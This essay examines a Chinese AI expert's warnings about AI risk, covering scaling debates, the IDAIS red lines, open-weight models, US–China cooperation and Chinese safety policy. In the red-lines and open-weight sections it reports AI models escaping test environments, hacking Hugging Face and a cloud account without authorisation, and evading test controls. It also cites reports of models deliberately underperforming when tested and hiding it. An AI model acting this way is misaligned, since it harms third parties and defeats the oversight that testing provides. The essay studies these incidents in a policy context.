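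He reasons that AI is comparable to fire and electricity rather than to the personal computer or the mobile internet. In his view, data centres and power grids are therefore the foundation of a new era and should not be judged only by today's demand for AI models. He also said that spending on data centres was no larger a share of GDP than spending on railways had been in the nineteenth century, though he allowed that particular companies or shares might still be overpriced.

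The railways changed the world, but they are an awkward example because investors built too many of them too quickly, and the American boom ended in the financial panic of 1873. Infrastructure that stays useful for a century can still ruin its investors. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, was more worried about overbuilding. In March 2025, he warned that data centres might be going up faster than demand for AI services would grow, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Alibaba’s Tsai warns of a ‘bubble’ in AI data centre buildout* (2025). Tsai wasn't responding to Zhang, and Alibaba had just announced plans to invest more than $52 billion in AI.

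In the December 2025 conversation, Zhang said that China had a bubble in robotics, with hundreds of companies where the United States had a handful. He said that most of their robots still relied on remote control and that robots that could do any job were five to ten years away. Zhang chairs AAC Technologies, which sells parts for humanoid robots, so these remarks did not serve his commercial interest.

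Believing that AI will become extremely powerful is a reason to consider it both a good investment and a danger to humanity, so the two views are compatible. But Zhang's support for data centres conflicts with his warnings in practice. He told TMTPost that computing power was the ultimate bottleneck for AI, so building more data centres would ease the main constraint on developing the systems he fears.

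None of these interviews records anyone asking him about this. He came closest to an explanation in December 2025, when he said in a discussion about jobs that people can delay technological progress but can't stop it. If he applies this to the dangers too, it makes sense to let the construction continue and push for more safety research alongside it. But a delay could be valuable if safety research needs time to catch up, and he doesn't ask for one in these interviews.

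## Where others disagree with him

### Do bigger models lead to AGI?

Zhang's warning assumes that current methods will produce AI that surpasses human ability. At the March 2024 panel in Beijing, he defended this assumption by citing scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how models improve as their size, data and computing power grow. The moderator brought up Meta's Yann LeCun, who thought that training on text alone could not produce human-level intelligence. Zhang replied that people who expect this approach to reach its limits soon are "not real practitioners", in Bit Wise's translation.

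That was a weak reply, because LeCun had spent decades building neural networks. ByteDance's Li Hang, on the same panel, only partly agreed with Zhang. Li saw no limit to scaling yet, and he thought that training on images and video as well as text would help with what LeCun said was missing, a "world model", or internal picture of how things behave. But he doubted that AI would match human imagination within ten or twenty years, and he thought it could only approximate human creativity, emotion and free will. Zhang disputed only the point about emotion, which he thought a model might learn as a kind of reward. He left Li's other doubts unchallenged, which is hard to reconcile with his claim the same month that AGI would soon surpass people in every respect.

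Zhang's favourite evidence was Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which had produced realistic footage of a jeep on a mountain road without anyone programming in the laws of physics. When the moderator suggested that Sora was just imitating, Zhang cited the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he couldn't understand what he couldn't create. Zhang took this to mean that creating something proves understanding. But Feynman made creation a requirement for understanding, not proof of it, and a camera can also produce realistic footage of a jeep without understanding physics.

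Progress since then has mostly favoured Zhang. He described LeCun as believing that systems trained on data can't really reason. That view is hard to maintain now that general models have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved open research problems. According to Yicai, several winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, have jointly warned that relying too much on AI could "pollute" mathematical research. They would have little reason to worry if AI couldn't do the work. Li also seems to have been right when he predicted at the panel that AI would learn to prove theorems.

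But size alone doesn't explain the progress. OpenAI's o1 model, released six months after the panel, began the era of reasoning models, as Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes. Developers train these models to work through a problem before replying by rewarding correct answers. LeCun's narrower claim about text alone may therefore still be right.

Zhang acknowledged that the two sides also mean different things by AGI. AI's results in mathematics can't settle the question, because Li had already expected AI to master any task with a clear measure of success. A better test would be whether a general model can learn an unfamiliar physical job over several months as reliably as a new employee. Creativity is harder to test. Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, wrote in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026) that AI had overtaken the strongest human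 minds in logic but was still far behind in creativity. He left open whether it would stay behind.

An AI system can do damage long before it meets anyone's definition of AGI, though, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

### Have AI systems crossed the red lines?

That month OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model. They escaped their closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026) reports that the models had identified Hugging Face as a possible source of material for completing the test. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they had also gained access to a customer's account on the cloud platform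 Modal.

According to a heading in Yicai's September interview with Zhang, AI has already crossed the red lines. The text below it reports only his fear that AI has crossed some of them, and doesn't specify which ones he meant.

Cyberattacks are the obvious candidate. The IDAIS statement Zhang signed in 2024 rules out systems "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Hugging Face said an autonomous agent system ran the attack from start to finish, so the first condition, autonomy, is easy to meet.

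The harm is much less clear. ABC News gives no figure for losses. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models did. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The $100 million may be very different from what the attack cost. Delangue chose not to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), so a court is unlikely to calculate the damage.

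The signatories wrote "able to", which suggests that a model crosses the red line if it can cause serious losses, even if it hasn't yet. This is the more sensible reading, because a regulator who had to wait for serious losses couldn't use the rule to prevent them. A model that can break into a technology company unaided could probably cause serious losses somewhere, for example by deleting data, so the incident is strong evidence, though not proof, that AI has crossed this line. If the line requires actual losses, the public evidence doesn't show that the models crossed it.

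The models gained access to computers and accounts that nobody had authorised them to use. This looks like an undue increase in power, so the case on power seeking doesn't depend on losses. Someone could object that the access was only a means of finishing a test. The signatories didn't say whether a temporary gain counts, but they made no exception for one.

There is less evidence on the other red lines. ABC News doesn't report that the models copied themselves or helped anyone design a weapon. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, cites industry reports of models that noticed they were being tested, deliberately did worse and hid what they had done. The reports appear in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026 under the guidance of China's internet regulator. These reports would support Zhang's fear only if the models did this consistently, because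 the red line covers only consistent deception.

Complete records of the models' activity would help most, since they could show how much more damage the models were capable of. An independent estimate of the losses would help too, but people would still need to agree on what counts as "serious".

The incident supports Zhang's warning about harm that nobody intends, even if he is wrong about the red lines. It may not have been a loss of control in the larger sense, because OpenAI could still investigate the models and change how it tested them. Three months earlier, the scientists who met in London had described events in cybersecurity as a warning that loss of control might follow, according to Tsinghua University.

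### Are open-weight models safer?

In August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) mentions this in discussing the risks of open-weight models. But OpenAI's closed models had escaped a month earlier, so keeping a model's weights secret doesn't prevent this kind of failure.

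Zhang has emphasised both the benefits and the risks of open models. At the 2024 panel he said that open-source models were easier to verify and review, and that openness helped researchers while the field was still working out its methods. In 2026 he told Yicai that open-weight models were easy to fine-tune, or retrain for a new purpose, and carried a higher risk of misuse than closed ones.

Both remarks can be true. Anyone who downloads a model can study how it works without asking the developer, as a university laboratory might, but a criminal can also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Criminals can do more with models as they improve, which may explain why Zhang now puts more weight on misuse. Yicai doesn't report that he has changed his mind about inspection.

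Xue Lan of Tsinghua, also on the 2024 panel, was less worried about openness. He wanted basic research to be open and commercial products closed, as in other sciences. He argued that people who intend to do evil will find a way whether a model is open or closed, so governments should build systems to stop abuse of both kinds of model.

This underestimates how much convenience matters. A determined expert may find another way, but many people with bad intentions are neither determined nor expert. TC260 warns that attackers can now carry out complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. Safeguards that stop most of these people are useful even if they don't stop everyone.

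Li Hang gave a commercial explanation instead. He agreed with the former Microsoft executive Harry Shum that the leading company won't open its models, and neither will the second if it wants to catch up. The third and fourth might, he said, to gain an advantage. If he is right, Chinese companies will have less reason to share their models as they approach the lead. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that rising training costs also make closed models more tempting as a source of revenue.

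TC260 sees faults in both closed and open models. The maker of a closed model sets its safety rules alone, and outsiders struggle to audit them. Users of an open model can weaken or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy.

Open models also help defenders. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the July break-in because more tightly restricted American models were less useful.

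Whether to release a model's weights probably depends on how capable the model is. Before release, testers could remove its safeguards and measure how much it helps with cyberattacks or weapons. If it adds little to what people can already do, the benefits of inspection probably outweigh the risk. Easier inspection doesn't justify releasing a model that adds a lot, because nobody can undo the release.

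### Can rivals cooperate?

Such a test would work best if every country with advanced models used it. Zhang told Yicai that national interests should give way when humanity's survival is at risk, and called "zero-sum" thinking short-sighted. But he accepted that if one country stops, another will catch up.

Supporters of competing argue that a country that slows down alone gives up economic and military advantages, while a rival develops the dangerous technology anyway. *Red Lines*, published in June 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes China's advanced AI systems as "a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security." (The title is unrelated to the Beijing list.) President Trump has repeatedly called slowing AI a hoax, according to Yicai.

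Chinese officials have similar fears about American AI. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. Each government can therefore point to the other's models as a reason to build its own. The Chinese scientist Gong Ke argues against stopping for reasons that don't depend on rivalry. In Caixin's *对话龚克* (2026), he says that failing to develop AI is the greatest danger, and that demanding absolute safety would halt progress. He wants engineers to build ethical rules into AI systems as they design them.

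Zhang proposes international supervision, though he thinks AI is harder to police than nuclear weapons because it leaves fewer physical traces and many competing companies are developing it. The point about traces is strongest for finished models, which someone can copy without leaving any sign that a satellite could detect. But training an advanced model takes large data centres and a great deal of electricity, as Zhang often points out when he defends investment in them. Inspectors could find a big data centre, although they would need access or special monitoring equipment to know what was running inside. The number of companies is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because most cannot afford to train the most advanced models. Supervising a few dozen large developers would be hard, but much easier than supervising everyone who writes software.

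IDAIS's 2024 Venice statement suggested that an international body could eventually set standards for verification methods, enforced through market access as in the Beijing plan. Restricting market access would put pressure on companies, but not on secret military projects, which have no customers.

Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, doubts that countries could agree on what to supervise. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, asks why even a threat to human survival has not united people, and concludes that governments and companies now compete to define the risk. For example, American attention to "frontier models" makes American companies essential partners in controlling them. Dong thinks a single global framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and would rather let different systems of governance compete and learn from each other.

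One of Dong's examples is China's claim that AI safety is "a global public good", which challenges Western dominance of the subject. The Venice statement has the same phrase in its title. This shows how hard it is to find neutral language, but not that the scientists were promoting Chinese policy.

Learning from competing sets of rules works well for problems like biased hiring software, because other countries can avoid repeating one country's mistake. It works badly for the danger Zhang has in mind, because if an uncontrollable AI system escaped from the country with the weakest rules, people everywhere would suffer and there might be no chance to try again.

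The two governments have at least discussed a narrower problem. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary said they were negotiating protocols to keep AI from being misused in cyberattacks, according to a machine-written summary, OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026). Both were worried about people outside government getting hold of advanced models and wanted to avoid stifling innovation. Neither side has to give up its position in the race to protect itself from criminals, so these talks are weak evidence for the larger cooperation Zhang wants. An agreement to delay a valuable model, with inspectors to confirm the delay, would be far better evidence.

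### Do warnings like his affect Chinese policy?

Chinese policy documents increasingly mention the dangers that worry Zhang. In September 2024, the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework included a scenario in which future AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times. The second version, a year later, added preventing loss of control as a principle. In the third version, TC260 warns that AI is showing signs of improving itself and calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic risks.

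Xi Jinping said in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote for DigiChina that the speech contained his first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI.

In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), Singer, Elmgren and Guest thought that safety-minded experts may have helped bring about this kind of change. They studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents the country in talks with foreign AI safety institutes, and cited an earlier speech by Xi as a sign that its members might be influencing the leadership. But they thought the government supported the network mainly to take part in global discussions, and that economic growth remained the government's more immediate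 priority.

Others doubt that Chinese officials mean by *anquan* what foreign researchers mean by "safety". China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, examined standards that the internet regulator issued in March 2025. Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions every month. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity. If a model fails, the regulator can keep it off the Chinese market.

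In *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily likewise presents AI *anquan* as part of national security. Even the phrase "red lines" can mislead. When senior officials called for them in November 2025, they meant legal limits on AI, according to *Senior officials call for legal 'red lines' in AI development* (Jiang, 2025). There is no sign that they had the Beijing statement in mind.

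The third framework contains both meanings. TC260 worries about models that escape human control, but also about illegal content and foreign export controls that cut off China's chip supply. It calls promoting innovation the "first priority". Arcesati thinks Xi's speech is similarly ambiguous, because "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks it is unclear whether Xi shares foreign researchers' concern about models with the wrong goals.

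Chinese leaders have probably become more worried about losing control of AI, but the tests for political content are still more specific than those for loss of control. This may be changing. Guidelines issued in May 2026 tell developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents, and Schaefer expects stricter testing before release. The clearest proof of a change would be a regulator delaying a valuable Chinese model because it might escape human control.

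Even then, it would be hard to know whose warnings had mattered. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests that China's leaders now pay more attention to safety because Chinese models are approaching the frontier and the government wants credibility abroad. The July break-in may have influenced the third framework, which describes a model entering real outside systems to improve its test score.

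Both the 2024 scenario and the red lines that scientists had agreed on in Beijing six months earlier cover self-copying and power seeking. The scenario did not necessarily come from the red lines, because these ideas were familiar in China before the red lines were agreed. BAAI's Huang Tiejun had co-written a paper on the risks of AGI in 2021, according to Logogram.

Singer and colleagues list BAAI among the institutions that have done substantial work on testing AI for safety, while Logogram says it hasn't been a major producer of safety research. BAAI belongs to the network that Singer and colleagues studied, but the influential figures they single out are the former diplomat Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan.

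No document or official account credits Zhang with a change in Chinese policy. The closest known connection is the March 2024 meeting. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account, says officials there responded enthusiastically to a statement that he and many others had signed.
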